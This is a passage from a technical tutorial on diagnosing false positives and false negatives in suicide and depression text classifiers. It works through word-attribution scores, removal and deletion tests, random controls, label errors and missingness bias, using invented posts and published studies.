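| "I'm not suicidal" | 0 | 0.50 |
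| "I'm just tired" | −1 | 0.27 |
| "I've never been suicidal, just tired" | +4 | 0.98 |
| "I'm not just tired, I'm suicidal" | +1 | 0.73 |

Deleting "not" raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.98, so the classifier does use the word. Deleting "tired" lowers the probability to 0.50, so "tired" contributes to it. Deleting the whole denial lowers it further, to 0.27, which matches the score of +2 for the phrase "not suicidal".

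The last two edits show that the hypothesis was too simple. "Never" has no effect, and "not" lowers the output even when it negates something other than "suicidal". If a developer acted on the first hypothesis and strengthened the effect of "not" from −3 to −5, the output for the original post would fall to 0.27, as it should. But the output for "I'm not just tired, I'm suicidal" would fall to 0.27 too, and the classifier would miss a plain disclosure. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would have the same result.

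Rewriting whole sentences makes a better test than deleting words, which can leave text that nobody would write. The output should stay on the same side of the threshold when an edit keeps the correct label and cross it when an edit changes that label. Even a clear result applies only to the edited post, so the developer should repeat the edits on a few dozen other denials before calling the error a general fault. Formal removal metrics provide a similar test for whole datasets.

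Counting comes last. Suppose that 24 of the classifier's 40 false positives contain a denial. That sounds conclusive, but it depends on how many of the true negatives contain one too. The useful figure is the share of non-suicidal posts with the pattern that the classifier flags:

flag rate with the pattern = false positives with it / (false positives with it + true negatives with it)

Suppose 24 of a classifier's 40 false positives contain a denial. Whether denials are related to the errors depends on how many true negatives also contain one. If 36 of the 760 true negatives do, the classifier flags 40% of non-suicidal posts with denials (24 of 60) and 2% of those without (16 of 740). If 456 do, it flags 5% of both groups, and denials are unrelated to the errors. For false negatives, the same calculation uses the true positives as the comparison group.

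A keyword search is a poor way to find the pattern. Garg and colleagues searched the text around 15,585 annotated passages in hospital notes for words about the past, such as "previous" and "ago", and found them in 19.6% of the passages. A program that checks which phrase a word modifies found a reference to the past in 8.4%. For words of uncertainty, such as "may", the figures were 9.4% and 1.0%. Most of the words the keyword search found evidently qualified something other than the patient's suicidality. Anyone counting denials should therefore read a sample of the hits and correct the count.

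### A false negative with nothing to highlight

Another invented post reads, "I've found my dog a good home. Nobody will have to worry about me much longer." An annotator labels it suicidal. The made-up classifier responds only to "suicidal", "tired" and "not", so its output stays at the baseline of −2 (a probability of 0.12) and it misses the post. Leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give every word a score of 0.

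Those zeros are correct, since no word moved the output away from the baseline's, but they are nearly useless for understanding the error. The classifier missed the post because it never learned to connect giving away a pet with suicide. Word scores reflect only the connections a model has learned, so they can't identify a missing one.

A real transformer would rarely give exact zeros. It might give "worry" +0.2 and "good" −0.3. Deleting "good" would raise the probability only from 0.11 to 0.14, so the classifier would still miss the post, although a reader could easily take the negative score to mean that "good" had caused the miss. When all the scores are this small, their signs explain very little about why the classifier missed the post.

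The scores are more helpful when large positive and negative ones cancel. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction in Behavioral Health* describes two patients who had injured themselves to cope with distress and denied wanting to die. The language model was instructed to count such behaviour whatever the patient said about intent, but it sometimes classified the notes as negative. The guide hypothesizes that the denials outweighed the recorded behaviour. If so, the words describing self-injury should have large positive scores, the denials should have large negative ones, and removing the denials should change the classification to positive.

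*What is Missing?* (2026) describes a related problem in image classifiers. If a model relies on the absence of a feature to recognise a class, the feature won't appear in explanations of typical images of that class, because it isn't there to score. The paper proposes explaining the same class on images that contain the feature. For a suicide classifier, that means explaining "not suicidal" on posts that the model flags. The words that count most against the label in those posts are the ones whose absence makes other posts look safe. With two labels, they are the top words for "suicidal".

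Rewriting the post is a more direct test. Adding "I'm suicidal" to the post about the dog raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.95, so the classifier can recognise an explicit statement alongside the rest of the text, and the indirect wording probably caused the miss. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) defines a robustness gap that measures this over a dataset. The gap is the difference in recall or F1 between posts with explicit suicidal ideation and posts with implicit ideation. If a classifier finds 95% of the explicit posts and 60% of the implicit ones, its gap in recall is 0.35, which is more informative about its false negatives than near-zero word scores are.

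### Marker words in Arabic tweets

One recent study counted top-ranked words in a model's errors. For *Explainable detection of depression in Arabic tweets*, Salehi, Raissi and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on tweets from Saudi Arabia. They tested it on 616 tweets and found 58 false negatives and 67 false positives. Together with the reported recall, this implies about 74 true positives and 417 true negatives. They then took the ten depressive markers with the highest average absolute SHAP values and counted how often each occurred in the two groups of errors. Six of the ten are shown here in translation, with the number of tweets worked out from the percentages:

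| Marker | In 58 false negatives | In 67 false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Lethargy | 5.2% (3) | 19.4% (13) |
| Numbness | 1.7% (1) | 10.4% (7) |
| Lack of energy | 0% | 9.0% (6) |
| Distress | 0% | 6.0% (4) |
| My psyche | 0% | 4.5% (3) |
| Tired | 0% | 4.5% (3) |

It is tempting to conclude that the word for lethargy causes false alarms. That depends on how often the word occurs in the true negatives, which Salehi and colleagues don't report. Their count covers only the two groups of errors. Three possible values give very different answers:

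| Assumed rate in the true negatives | Flagged with the word | Flagged without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (4 tweets) | 13 of 17 (76%) | 54 of 467 (12%) |
| 10% (42 tweets) | 13 of 55 (24%) | 54 of 429 (13%) |
| 19.4% (81 tweets) | 13 of 94 (14%) | 54 of 390 (14%) |

The first row is probably closest to the truth, since the word is among the most common in the depressed tweets and usually pushes the output toward "depressed". But a word can cause false alarms and still be good evidence. Of the model's 141 flags, 74 (about 52%) were correct. If more than 14 of the true positives contained the word for lethargy, then flags on tweets with that word were correct more often than average, and removing it would probably make the model worse. Salehi and colleagues don't report how often those flags were correct either.

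At least 47 of the 58 false negatives contained none of the ten markers. Salehi and colleagues' main conclusion is that this confirms the model relies on clinically interpretable features. But they chose the markers because those words had the largest effects on the model's output for these same tweets. Tweets with words that push the output strongly toward "depressed" tend to get flagged, so the tweets the model misses will mostly lack those words. This would happen with any classifier, even one whose top words had no clinical meaning.

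Missing markers would help to explain the misses if most of the 74 true positives, the depressed tweets that the model caught, contained a marker. If most of them also lacked one, something else must separate the caught tweets from the missed ones. The only evidence on correct decisions comes from two individual tweets. In the true positive, the strongest word meant roughly "I was let down". It raised the probability by 0.33 and isn't among the ten markers. The true negative lacked the leading markers, as did the false negative that Salehi and colleagues explained.

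That false negative also shows how SHAP can score missing words. The classifier receives a number for each of 1,500 words and word pairs, with a zero for any that the tweet lacks, and SHAP scores each of these inputs. The absence of "lack of energy", the model's most influential marker, typically lowered the probability by only about 0.01. The output for the missed tweet was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.545. One word in the tweet contributed −0.12 and another +0.06, which leaves about −0.335 for everything else. Salehi and colleagues call the absence of high-impact markers the deciding factor, but the published figures don't show how much of the −0.335 came from their absence.

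They also ran the model on 10,000 tweets from another collection, where it missed 74% of those labelled depressed. Of its 20 most influential features, 16 were the same as before, but this is weak evidence that the model works well on new data, because both lists explain the same trained model.

### Common types of error

Published error analyses describe many of the same patterns. The table pairs each with an invented post and an edit that would test it:

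| Pattern | Example | Usual error | Test edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | "I'm not suicidal, just tired" | False positive | Remove the whole denial |
| Question about suicide | "Why do people become suicidal?" | False positive | Ask the same question about another condition |
| Third-person account | "My brother is suicidal. How can I help?" | False positive | Change "my brother is" to "I am" |
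| Quotation | "My favourite song goes 'I want to disappear'" | Either | Remove the reference to the song |
| Advocacy | "It's suicide prevention week. Check on your friends." | False positive | Change the subject to heart disease |
| Humour or figure of speech | "This homework is killing me" | False positive | Replace the phrase with "is very hard" |
| Past event | "I was suicidal at 19. I'm glad I stayed." | False positive | Change the past tense to the present |
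| Indirect death wish | "Nobody will have to worry about me much longer" | False negative | State the wish directly |
| Long distress, low intent | Ten lines of despair, then "I wouldn't act on it" | Risk level too high | Shorten the despair and keep the last line |

For *PsyGUARD*, Qiu, Ma and Lan (2024) sorted 14,800 Chinese texts, mostly from counselling dialogues, into eleven categories. Their RoBERTa model classified about 92% of the test texts correctly. It mistook some questions about suicide and unrelated texts containing the word "death" for suicidal ideation. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to specific terms. The model also confused suicide attempts with other suicidal categories. The dataset has only 118 labels for attempts, so the test set would have had about a dozen, too few to show which wording caused the confusion.

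Under the labelling rules, asking whether death is a release counts as "exploration about suicide", a non-suicidal category, but stating that it is a release counts as active suicidal ideation. The question and the statement share nearly all their words, so scores for the content words can't explain why their labels differ. Asking about methods also counts as active ideation. Training a classifier to ignore every question about suicide would therefore prevent some false positives but cause dangerous false negatives.

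*Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, by Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026), covers many of the other types of error. The language model Llama-3-8B labeled posts from the social network Bluesky for two tasks, and two people checked a sample. In the broader task, which looked for people disclosing any mental-health problem, the model wrongly included awareness campaigns, support for other people, discussion of public figures, and everyday uses of words like "depressing". In the suicide task it mostly made the opposite error, missing short posts, indirect death wishes, and quoted statements that the human readers took as the writer's own feelings. Quotation can lead to errors in both directions, since people sometimes quote a lyric to express their own feelings.

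Chhetri and colleagues don't count how often each type of error occurred, and they leave computing word scores and editing posts to future work. Their categories are good hypotheses about what causes the errors, but they still need testing. The cause also needs testing in an example from *PAT*, by Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2026), where a search for posts about symptoms picks up the word "cry" in praise of a beautiful film.

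Many errors on clinical notes concern when events happened. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* reports an emergency department note that the model flagged with a probability of 0.99, although the reference label was "not self-harm". The note recorded a psychiatric history and past self-harm but no new injuries, and SHAP gave high scores to the words about the history. These scores suggest that the history caused the false positive. Removing the history while keeping the rest of the note would test this.

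Long posts can also cause errors in a model's severity ratings. In *Weakly-Supervised Methods for Suicide Risk Assessment*, Yang, Zhang and Muresan (2021) describe a low-risk Reddit user whom their model rated as high-risk. The user had written at length about despair and briefly expressed doubt that they would act on it. After marking the relevant phrases by hand, Yang and colleagues concluded that the amount of negative language had caused the error.

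Their explanation is plausible, but their text processing suggests two others. They removed stop words, so the model may never have received the negation that expressed the doubt. Restoring the stop words would test this. They also split long posts into passages and averaged the passages' vectors, so a remark in one of ten passages would have had only a tenth of the weight. Moving the remark into a short post of its own would test that.

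With graded labels, most errors are between neighbouring levels. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, by Patil, Tao and Gedhu (2025), tested five language models, all since superseded, on r/SuicideWatch posts with seven levels of severity. The best model matched the human label 73% of the time. The models often confused suicidal thoughts that included intent with those that did not, and plans with attempts. Some also rated emotional posts as suicidal when the annotators had found no suicidal thoughts. For errors like these, the word scores should explain why the model chose one level rather than the other.

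A denial of suicidal thoughts is only weak evidence that the writer has none, so a service may still want to flag the post if the rest of it is alarming. If the reference label is negative, that flag counts as a false positive but is not necessarily a mistake for the service, and the labelling rules may need changing before the model does.

### When the label is wrong

Some apparent errors are correct predictions scored against a wrong label. In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Karnam and Joshi (2026) tested language models on 50 posts from r/SuicideWatch, all labelled unsafe because of the forum they came from. Every version of the system that produced classifications missed the same five posts. Two explicitly denied suicidal intent, one was from a caregiver who wanted to help someone else, and two expressed distress indirectly. If the first three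 are safe, the miss rate falls from 10% (5 of 50) to 4% (2 of 47).

Karnam and Joshi found more doubtful labels in a second dataset, of chatbot responses, where the miss rate stayed near 29% in every version. Some of the "missed" items were appropriate refusals that annotators had labelled unsafe. They argue that errors this consistent suggest a problem with the labels. It is reasonable to check the labels first, but the versions differed mainly in how they sampled and routed a language model's answers, so cases that the language model itself misjudges would be missed just as consistently. The two indirect posts may well be such cases.

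The Bluesky labels show how much this can distort an evaluation. Of the 152 sampled posts that Llama labelled as mental-health disclosures, the human reviewers rejected 110 (72%). If a classifier correctly rejected one of those 110, it would count as a false negative. In the suicide task, the reviewers judged 29 of the 238 posts labelled negative (12%) to be suicidal, so correctly flagging one would count as a false positive. The best mental-health classifier had an F1 of 0.905 against Llama's labels, but those labels had an F1 of only 0.431 against the human ones. The reviewers had no clinical training, and on the mental-health task they agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.595), so their labels aren't certain either.

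Repeated prediction errors can help find suspect labels. *Uncovering Misattributed Suicide Causes through Annotation Inconsistency Detection in Death Investigation Notes* (2024) flagged notes that models mispredicted more than a set number of times as possible annotation mistakes. In data from Ohio, this method flagged 14.8% of the labels for a family relationship crisis but only 1.5% of those for a mental-health crisis. Models trained without the flagged notes agreed better with the labels from other states, which suggests many of the flagged labels were wrong.

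A label that is hard for a model to predict may still be right. *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset for Detecting Presuicidal and Anti-Suicidal* (2026) checked Russian posts with dataset cartography, which tracks how confidently and consistently a model predicts each example's label during training. Most of the suspect posts from the "irrelevant" class were complex but correctly labeled. The labels for anti-suicidal signals did have a lot of real noise, mainly because the class names were too abstract, and the team redefined the classes before annotating again.

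Automatic correction is riskier than human review. Haque and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in a suicide-risk dataset, then used a clustering method to correct them. Their classifiers' accuracy rose from 49–58% with the noisy labels to 68–71% with the corrected ones. But real labelling errors are seldom random. On Bluesky they were concentrated in particular kinds of post, such as advocacy and indirect death wishes. A method that relabels posts to match similar ones could reinforce such errors.

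Rechecking only the model's errors biases the result in the model's favor, because a corrected label can only turn an error into a success. In Karnam and Joshi's sample, the 45 posts that the system flagged counted as correct and weren't rechecked. Some may be false positives that the forum label hides, since Krishnan and colleagues' psychiatrist found posts without personal risk in the same forum. A fairer check would mix the errors with a random sample of correct decisions and not tell the annotators which are which.

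## Testing whether the top words are the ones the model uses

Word scores can explain an error only if the classifier used the highlighted words. Rewriting a post tests this for one post at a time. In a removal test, a program checks a whole dataset by deleting the top-ranked words from every post, running the classifier again and recording how much the output changes. The result means little without a comparison, and researchers disagree about what it measures.

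### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard measures compare the full text with what is left after a removal:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top words alone)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, which means the prediction depends on its words, and low sufficiency, which means those words are enough to support the prediction. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) credits both measures to ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for text explanations.

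The made-up classifier gives "I'm not suicidal, just tired" a probability of 0.73. Removing "suicidal", the word with the highest score, lowers it to 0.27, so the comprehensiveness is 0.46. Keeping only "suicidal" raises it to 0.95, so the sufficiency is −0.22. It is negative because the word alone looks more suicidal to this classifier than the whole post does. Explanations with two words give these results:

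| Words in the explanation | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| suicidal | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.95 | −0.22 |
| suicidal, tired | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.98 | −0.25 |
| suicidal, not | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

On both measures, "suicidal, tired" gets a better result than "suicidal, not", although masking "not" changes the log-odds three times as much as masking "tired". Both results improve when the chosen words raise the probability, so an explanation does better by leaving out the denial. A strongly negative sufficiency is therefore a reason to check the omitted words for evidence against the label. Negative scores need a separate test, in which removing the most negative words should raise the probability. Removing "not" raises it from 0.73 to 0.98.

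The result also depends on how many words the program removes. Delaunay averages the result over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and reports the change in log-odds as well as in probability, because the probability of a confident prediction may barely change.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Instead of choosing a number of words, a developer can remove them one at a time from the highest score to the lowest and plot the probability after each step. This is the deletion curve. The insertion curve starts from the fully masked text and restores the words in the same order. With the Shapley ranking, the invented post gives:

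| Step | Word | Probability after deleting it | Probability after restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 1 | suicidal | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 2 | tired | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | I'm | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 4 | just | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 5 | not | 0.12 | 0.73 |

The area under each curve summarises it. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early, so the first area should be small and the second large. Here the areas are 0.21 and 0.86, with text length scaled to 1. They don't show that the insertion curve falls from 0.98 to 0.73 when "not" is added back at the end.

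### The random-word control

Removing any words from a text can change a classifier's output, so a removal test needs a control that removes the same number of words at random. In the invented post, removing one random word lowers the probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.46 for "suicidal". Keeping only one random word lowers it by 0.42. With the words in random order, both curves have an average area of 0.48. The ranking clearly beats chance on all four measures. Without the control, we could not tell whether 0.46 or 0.21 was a good result.

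Post length affects how demanding the control is. In a short post, random draws often include some of the top words by accident, which makes the ranking look worse than it is. Five random words from a 15-word post will usually include one or two of the top five. In a long post, the ranking is more likely to look better than it is, because many of the random words are ones like "the" and "and". *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* (Islam, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports that stop words made up 46–47% of the text in its Reddit posts. Almost any list of content words might beat a random draw from such posts. A stricter control would draw content words about as common as the ones in the explanation.

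### Words that three models agree on

Boulila and colleagues ran a removal test with a random control on a system that covers both depression and suicidal ideation. Their final system is an ensemble that averages the probabilities of three transformers (MentalBERT, MentalRoBERTa and RoBERTa-base), so two models can outweigh a third that is wrong. The researchers wanted to know whether this happens because the models use different words.

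They computed integrated gradients for 1,575 test posts, including all 75 schizophrenia posts and 500 from each of the other classes. They used a zero baseline and 20 steps, and explained the logit of the label each model predicted. They measured disagreement as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the models' lists of scores, so lists with scores in the same proportions give 0 and unrelated lists give about 1.

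Comparing models token by token can overstate how much their scores disagree. MentalBERT splits words into pieces differently from the two RoBERTa models, so the tenth token in one model may belong to a different word from the tenth token in another. When the researchers compared scores position by position, the disagreement was 0.679 even on the 1,250 posts that all three models had classified correctly. Adding the token scores into word scores first reduced it to 0.401, so about 40% of the apparent disagreement came from the way the models split the text.

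The disagreement rose to 0.904 on the 122 posts where the ensemble was right but at least one model was wrong. Part of that rise is automatic, because when models predict different labels, their explanations score words for different logits. Comparing only models that predicted the same label gives 0.610, still well above 0.401. The overlap between the models' top 20 words was no lower on these posts than on the others, but two lists typically share about 11 words. Boulila and colleagues therefore overstate the agreement when they conclude that the models largely agree on which words matter and differ over the sign and size of their scores.

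They then removed words from 98 posts in which exactly one model was wrong and which had at least 15 words to compare. They chose five words in each of three ways:

- **Divergent words** had much higher scores in the two correct models than in the wrong one.
- **Consensus words** had high scores in all three models and were not among the divergent words.
- **Random words** came from three separate draws.

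For comparison, they did the same with 282 posts that every model had classified correctly, where "divergent" meant the words whose scores varied most among the models. The table gives the share of posts on which the ensemble's decision stayed correct:

| Words removed | One model wrong (98 posts) | All models right (282 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Five random | 88.4% | 98.3% |
| Five consensus | 85.7% | 97.9% |
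| Five divergent | 41.8% | 81.2% |

The divergent words clearly mattered more than random ones. In 52 of the 57 posts where removing them changed the decision, the ensemble switched to the label that the wrong model had originally chosen. Boulila and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the disagreement itself is the cause. The divergent words may just be the most informative words in the post, and removing them also changes the context of the remaining words. They later write that the experiment establishes the "necessity" of the divergent words, which is too strong, since 41 of the 98 decisions stayed the same without them. Decisions on these posts were also easier to change in general, as random removal changed 11.6% of them, compared with 1.7% on the posts where all the models agreed.

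Removing five words that three models all scored highly changed hardly more decisions than removing five random words, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.22). This should worry anyone who displays word scores, because such words seem safe to highlight.

The scores could still be right, for several reasons. The test counts only changed decisions, so removing the consensus words may have lowered the probability a good deal without changing the label. The researchers had also set aside the divergent words first, and those may include the strongest ones. The choice of target may also explain the result. On these 98 posts, a consensus word supports the correct label in two models and a wrong label in the third. In the earlier three-label example, "hopeless" raised the logits of both "suicidal" and "depressed". Removing a word like that lowers both logits and can leave the choice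 between the two labels unchanged.

A word can therefore score high because it supports a label, even if it didn't affect which label the model chose. Repeating the experiment with contrastive scores, and recording probabilities as well as decisions, would show how much of the consensus result this explains.

### Removal tests on depression, triage and dementia

Islam and colleagues tested LIME explanations of an ensemble of four transformers. The ensemble labels posts with eight emotions linked to depression, including suicidal intent, and with four levels of severity. They masked the words that LIME ranked highest and measured how much the model's output fell. For the emotion labels, the probability fell by 0.13 with five words masked and by 0.25 with ten. For severity, it fell by 0.11 and 0.21.

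Islam and colleagues conclude that there is a clear causal link between the highlighted words and the predictions, but their results have no row for removing random words. That comparison is needed because, on the emotion task, removing words six to ten lowered the probability by another 0.12, almost as much as removing the first five. Either LIME barely separates its top five words from the next five, or removing any five words lowers the output.

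They also ran LIME five times on each post to test its stability. The top ten words had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.66 on the emotion task and 0.68 on severity, so two runs shared about eight words. Kendall's τ for the rankings was 0.56 and 0.58, where 1 means identical order. These results met the team's preset targets of 0.60 for overlap and 0.50 for τ, although the rarer emotions, including suicidal intent, barely met them at 0.61 and 0.51. Stable explanations are not necessarily faithful, and they acknowledge that LIME's explanations may not reflect the model's reasoning, so clinicians should treat them only as supportive evidence.

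Delaunay did include random rankings. The audit covers models that answer a fixed question with probabilities in a single pass, and one of its tests uses computer-generated emergency notes with planted warning signs such as very low blood pressure. The smallest model answered whether each patient needed immediate care:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Deletion area | Insertion area |
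|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.382 | 0.013 | 0.328 | 0.910 |
| LIME | 0.455 | −0.096 | 0.194 | 0.960 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.422 | −0.108 | 0.211 | 0.932 |
| Random | 0.052 | 0.366 | 0.643 | 0.604 |

All three methods beat the random ranking by a wide margin, so their top words did affect this model's answers. (Only 63% of those answers were right, but an explanation can be faithful to a wrong answer.) Delaunay attributes the negative sufficiency to neutral and distracting sentences, which lower the model's certainty in the full note. That is plausible for these notes, but the invented post has a negative sufficiency because the denial is missing from the words kept. Removing only the neutral sentences would show which explanation is right.

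The same experiment shows that plausibility can be a poor predictor of faithfulness. On notes the model answered correctly, 56% of leave-one-out's top words fell inside the planted warning signs, compared with 49% for KernelSHAP. A clinician would therefore tend to prefer leave-one-out, even though it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods.

A study of dementia detection gives a much less encouraging result. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, trained three versions of BERT to recognise dementia in transcripts of people describing a picture, and scored the tokens with integrated gradients. Two versions used an ordinary classification head. The third, which filled in a missing diagnosis word at the end of a prompt, was the most accurate, at 83% against 81% for the others. Masking the top 20% of the tokens that counted toward dementia lowered the third version's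 predicted probability of dementia by only 0.006, compared with 0.014 and 0.043 for the other two. Restoring the top half of those tokens to masked transcripts raised the probability by about 0.12 in the other two versions but lowered it by 0.09 in the third.

Many of that model's top words, such as "cookies" and "reach", came from the picture. The removal tests give little reason to think the model relied on these words, though a reader might have taken them as signs of how people with dementia describe a scene. SHAP didn't settle the question, because it agreed with integrated gradients on the direction of 11 of 20 leading tokens, about what chance would give. These figures are rough, since there were only 48 test transcripts and the SHAP scores came from a single training run, but they show that a classifier can be accurate while its word scores fail a basic test.

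### Redundant words

A removal test can also score a good explanation badly if the post contains words that can replace each other. In the earlier example with the synonyms "hopeless" and "despairing", removing either word alone gives a comprehensiveness of 0, but removing both gives 0.83.

Delaunay tested this with a known answer. The instructions told each model to treat a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained any one of two or three code words, such as "velvet". All the code words then appeared in the note, so removing one left the probability near 1. The results cover the cases in which the models followed the rule:

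| | Two code words: share found | Two code words: comprehensiveness | Three code words: share found | Three code words: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 71% | 0.464 | 64% | 0.444 |
| LIME | 89% | 0.620 | 57% | 0.440 |
| KernelSHAP | 100% | 0.722 | 100% | 0.618 |

Comprehensiveness worked here. It was highest for the method that found all the code words, because the test removed up to half of each note, which was enough to remove the whole group. If a test removes five words from a long post in which the writer expresses despair ten times, a small fall in probability is weak evidence against the explanation. Plotting the whole deletion curve helps avoid misreading such a result, because a group of redundant words appears as a flat stretch followed by a sudden drop.

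### Text that no classifier was trained on

The more words a test removes to deal with redundancy, the less the post resembles the training data, and the classifier may respond to the damage rather than to the loss of those particular words. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, call this systematic distortion missingness bias. In their example, a model detects a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the image, even though the tumour is still visible.

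They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each label on full and on damaged inputs:

missingness bias = Σ_k q_k · log(q_k / p_k)

Here p_k is the share of full inputs that get label k, and q_k is the share of damaged inputs that get it. If a classifier labels 20% of full posts "suicidal" but only 5% of posts with half their words masked, the bias is 0.09. A bias of 0 means the shares are the same.

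This measure assumes that randomly removing words should leave the mix of labels unchanged, which is doubtful for a suicide classifier. Removing half the words in a post may remove the only sentence about suicide, and "not suicidal" is then a reasonable label for the rest. Some of the 0.09 would then be a correct response to missing evidence.

Delaunay's results suggest that the way words are removed can change the scores considerably. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, deleting random words gave a comprehensiveness of 0.195, while replacing them with a mask symbol not used in the model's first stage of training gave 0.297. For KernelSHAP's top words, comprehensiveness fell from 0.658 with deletion to 0.584 with masks. The advantage over random words therefore shrank from 0.46 to 0.29, although the model and the purpose of the ranking were the same. Islam and colleagues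 found smaller differences on their emotion task, where the probability fell by 0.28 with deletion, 0.25 with masks and 0.23 with a symbol for unknown words. They recommend masking because its results varied least, but that doesn't show that it comes closest to measuring a word's real effect.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde raise the same concern about their own results, especially for the transcripts with half the tokens masked. Comparing against random removal helps because that also damages the text, but it can't correct for damage that depends on which words are missing. For example, "I'm not, just tired" is odd in a different way from "I'm suicidal, just tired".

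### Reducing the effect of damaged text

One response, called ROAR, is to remove the top-ranked words from both the training and test texts, train a new model and measure how much accuracy falls. The new model is then tested on the same kind of damaged text it was trained on. But the explanations were computed for the original model, and the new one may learn to rely on words that the original ignored. If "hopeless" is removed from every post, the new model can use "despairing" instead, and accuracy may hardly change even though the original depended on "hopeless".

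A team can instead train the classifier on partly masked posts from the beginning. This avoids the mismatch, because the team tests the same model it deploys. The team needs control over the training, though, and usually doesn't have it when it rents a language model from a company. It also has to check that training on masked posts hasn't made the classifier less accurate on real ones, or taught it to call a post suicidal even when the evidence is masked.

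Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction called MCal, which needs only the model's logits. It leaves the classifier as it is and adjusts the logits z for damaged texts:

corrected logits = W·z + b

A program chooses W and b so that the corrected prediction for a damaged text matches the original prediction for the full text. With two labels, W and b contain only six numbers. Because the bias grows with the amount of damage, the researchers recommend a separate correction for each proportion of missing words. LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans had better sufficiency after the correction. For text, the paper reports a lower missingness bias on medical exam questions, but it compares explanations only for the scans.

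MCal could hide part of a word's real effect in a suicide classifier. Without "suicidal", the invented post gets log-odds of −1, which is sensible for the remaining words. MCal's training would count this as an error, because the full post got the label "suicidal", and would push the log-odds back up. MCal also receives only the logits, not which words are missing, so it can't correct the specific confusion in "I'm not, just tired". A developer who tries MCal should check that it preserves the effects of clearly decisive words.

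Filling the gaps with realistic words avoids much of the damage. A second language model can suggest several words that fit, and the program averages the classifier's output over them. But that model may fill the gap in "I'm not ___, just tired" with "suicidal" or a near-synonym, which would leave the evidence in the text.

Rewriting posts by hand gives the most control. Changing "I'm not suicidal, just tired" to "I'm not hungry, just tired" removes the word being tested and leaves a sentence a person might write. A second rewrite of similar size, such as changing "tired" to "sleepy", provides a comparison. If the first rewrite changes the output far more than the second across a few dozen posts, that is better evidence that the model uses the top words than a large comprehensiveness score from masked text. Rewriting is slow, so it makes sense to run removal tests on the whole dataset and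 rewrite a sample of posts, including some where the removal test gave a surprising result.

### Criteria that rank explanations differently

Even with perfectly natural text, different tests can prefer different explanations. Suppose the synonym post also contains "tired", which adds 1 to the log-odds, so that the full post has a probability of 0.98. Compare two one-word explanations:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
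|---|---|---|
| hopeless | 0 | 0.03 |
| tired | 0.03 | 0.71 |

"Tired" scores higher on comprehensiveness, because "despairing" makes up for the loss of "hopeless", but "hopeless" scores higher on sufficiency, because it is nearly enough for the prediction on its own. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third criterion, infidelity.

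Infidelity tests the size of the scores as well as their order. It adds up the scores of the removed words, subtracts the actual change in the output, squares the difference, and averages the result over many removals. Lower is better. In "I'm not suicidal, just tired", each leave-one-out score is exactly the effect of removing that word. If the test removes one word at a time, infidelity on the log-odds is therefore 0 for leave-one-out, compared with 0.9 for the Shapley values. The ranking reverses if the test removes all the words at once, with 0 for the Shapley values and 9 for leave-one-out.

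Shanklin and colleagues compare eight criteria and find that they test three kinds of claim: that the scores predict changes in the output, that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, and that those words are enough to support it. They argue that no criterion is correct for every purpose, because a list of highlighted words doesn't show which of these claims is meant. In their case study, on the reasons US lenders must give for refusing credit, the law helps to determine which one is.

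Their argument applies well to suicide and depression classifiers. A display with the message "the system flagged this message because of these words" implies that the flag depends on those words, so comprehensiveness is the relevant test. If a service shows counsellors only the highlighted words to save reading time, the relevant test is sufficiency, which measures whether those words are enough to reproduce the prediction. If a display puts a number on every word, readers may compare and add the numbers, so it should pass a test like infidelity. A team should choose the criterion, the number of words and the removal method before it sees any results, since otherwise it can almost always find a combination that favours its preferred explanation.

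## Why correctly computed scores can still mislead

A word score can be exact, stable from run to run and faithful by the removal tests, and still lead a reader to a false conclusion about the classifier. One reason is that words affect the classifier's output in combination, and a list with one score per word can't show this. Another is that equally accurate classifiers can rely on different words, so a list that is right for one classifier may be wrong for its replacement.

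### Three classifiers with the same scores

The made-up classifier from the earlier sections gives "I'm not suicidal, just tired" log-odds of +1, with Shapley values of −1.5 for "not", +3.5 for "suicidal" and +1 for "tired". Call it classifier A and compare it with two others:

- A: −2 + 5·suicidal + 1·tired − 3·(not × suicidal)
- B: −2 − 1.5·not + 3.5·suicidal + 1·tired
- C: −2 + 2·not + 7·suicidal + 1·tired − 7·(not × suicidal)

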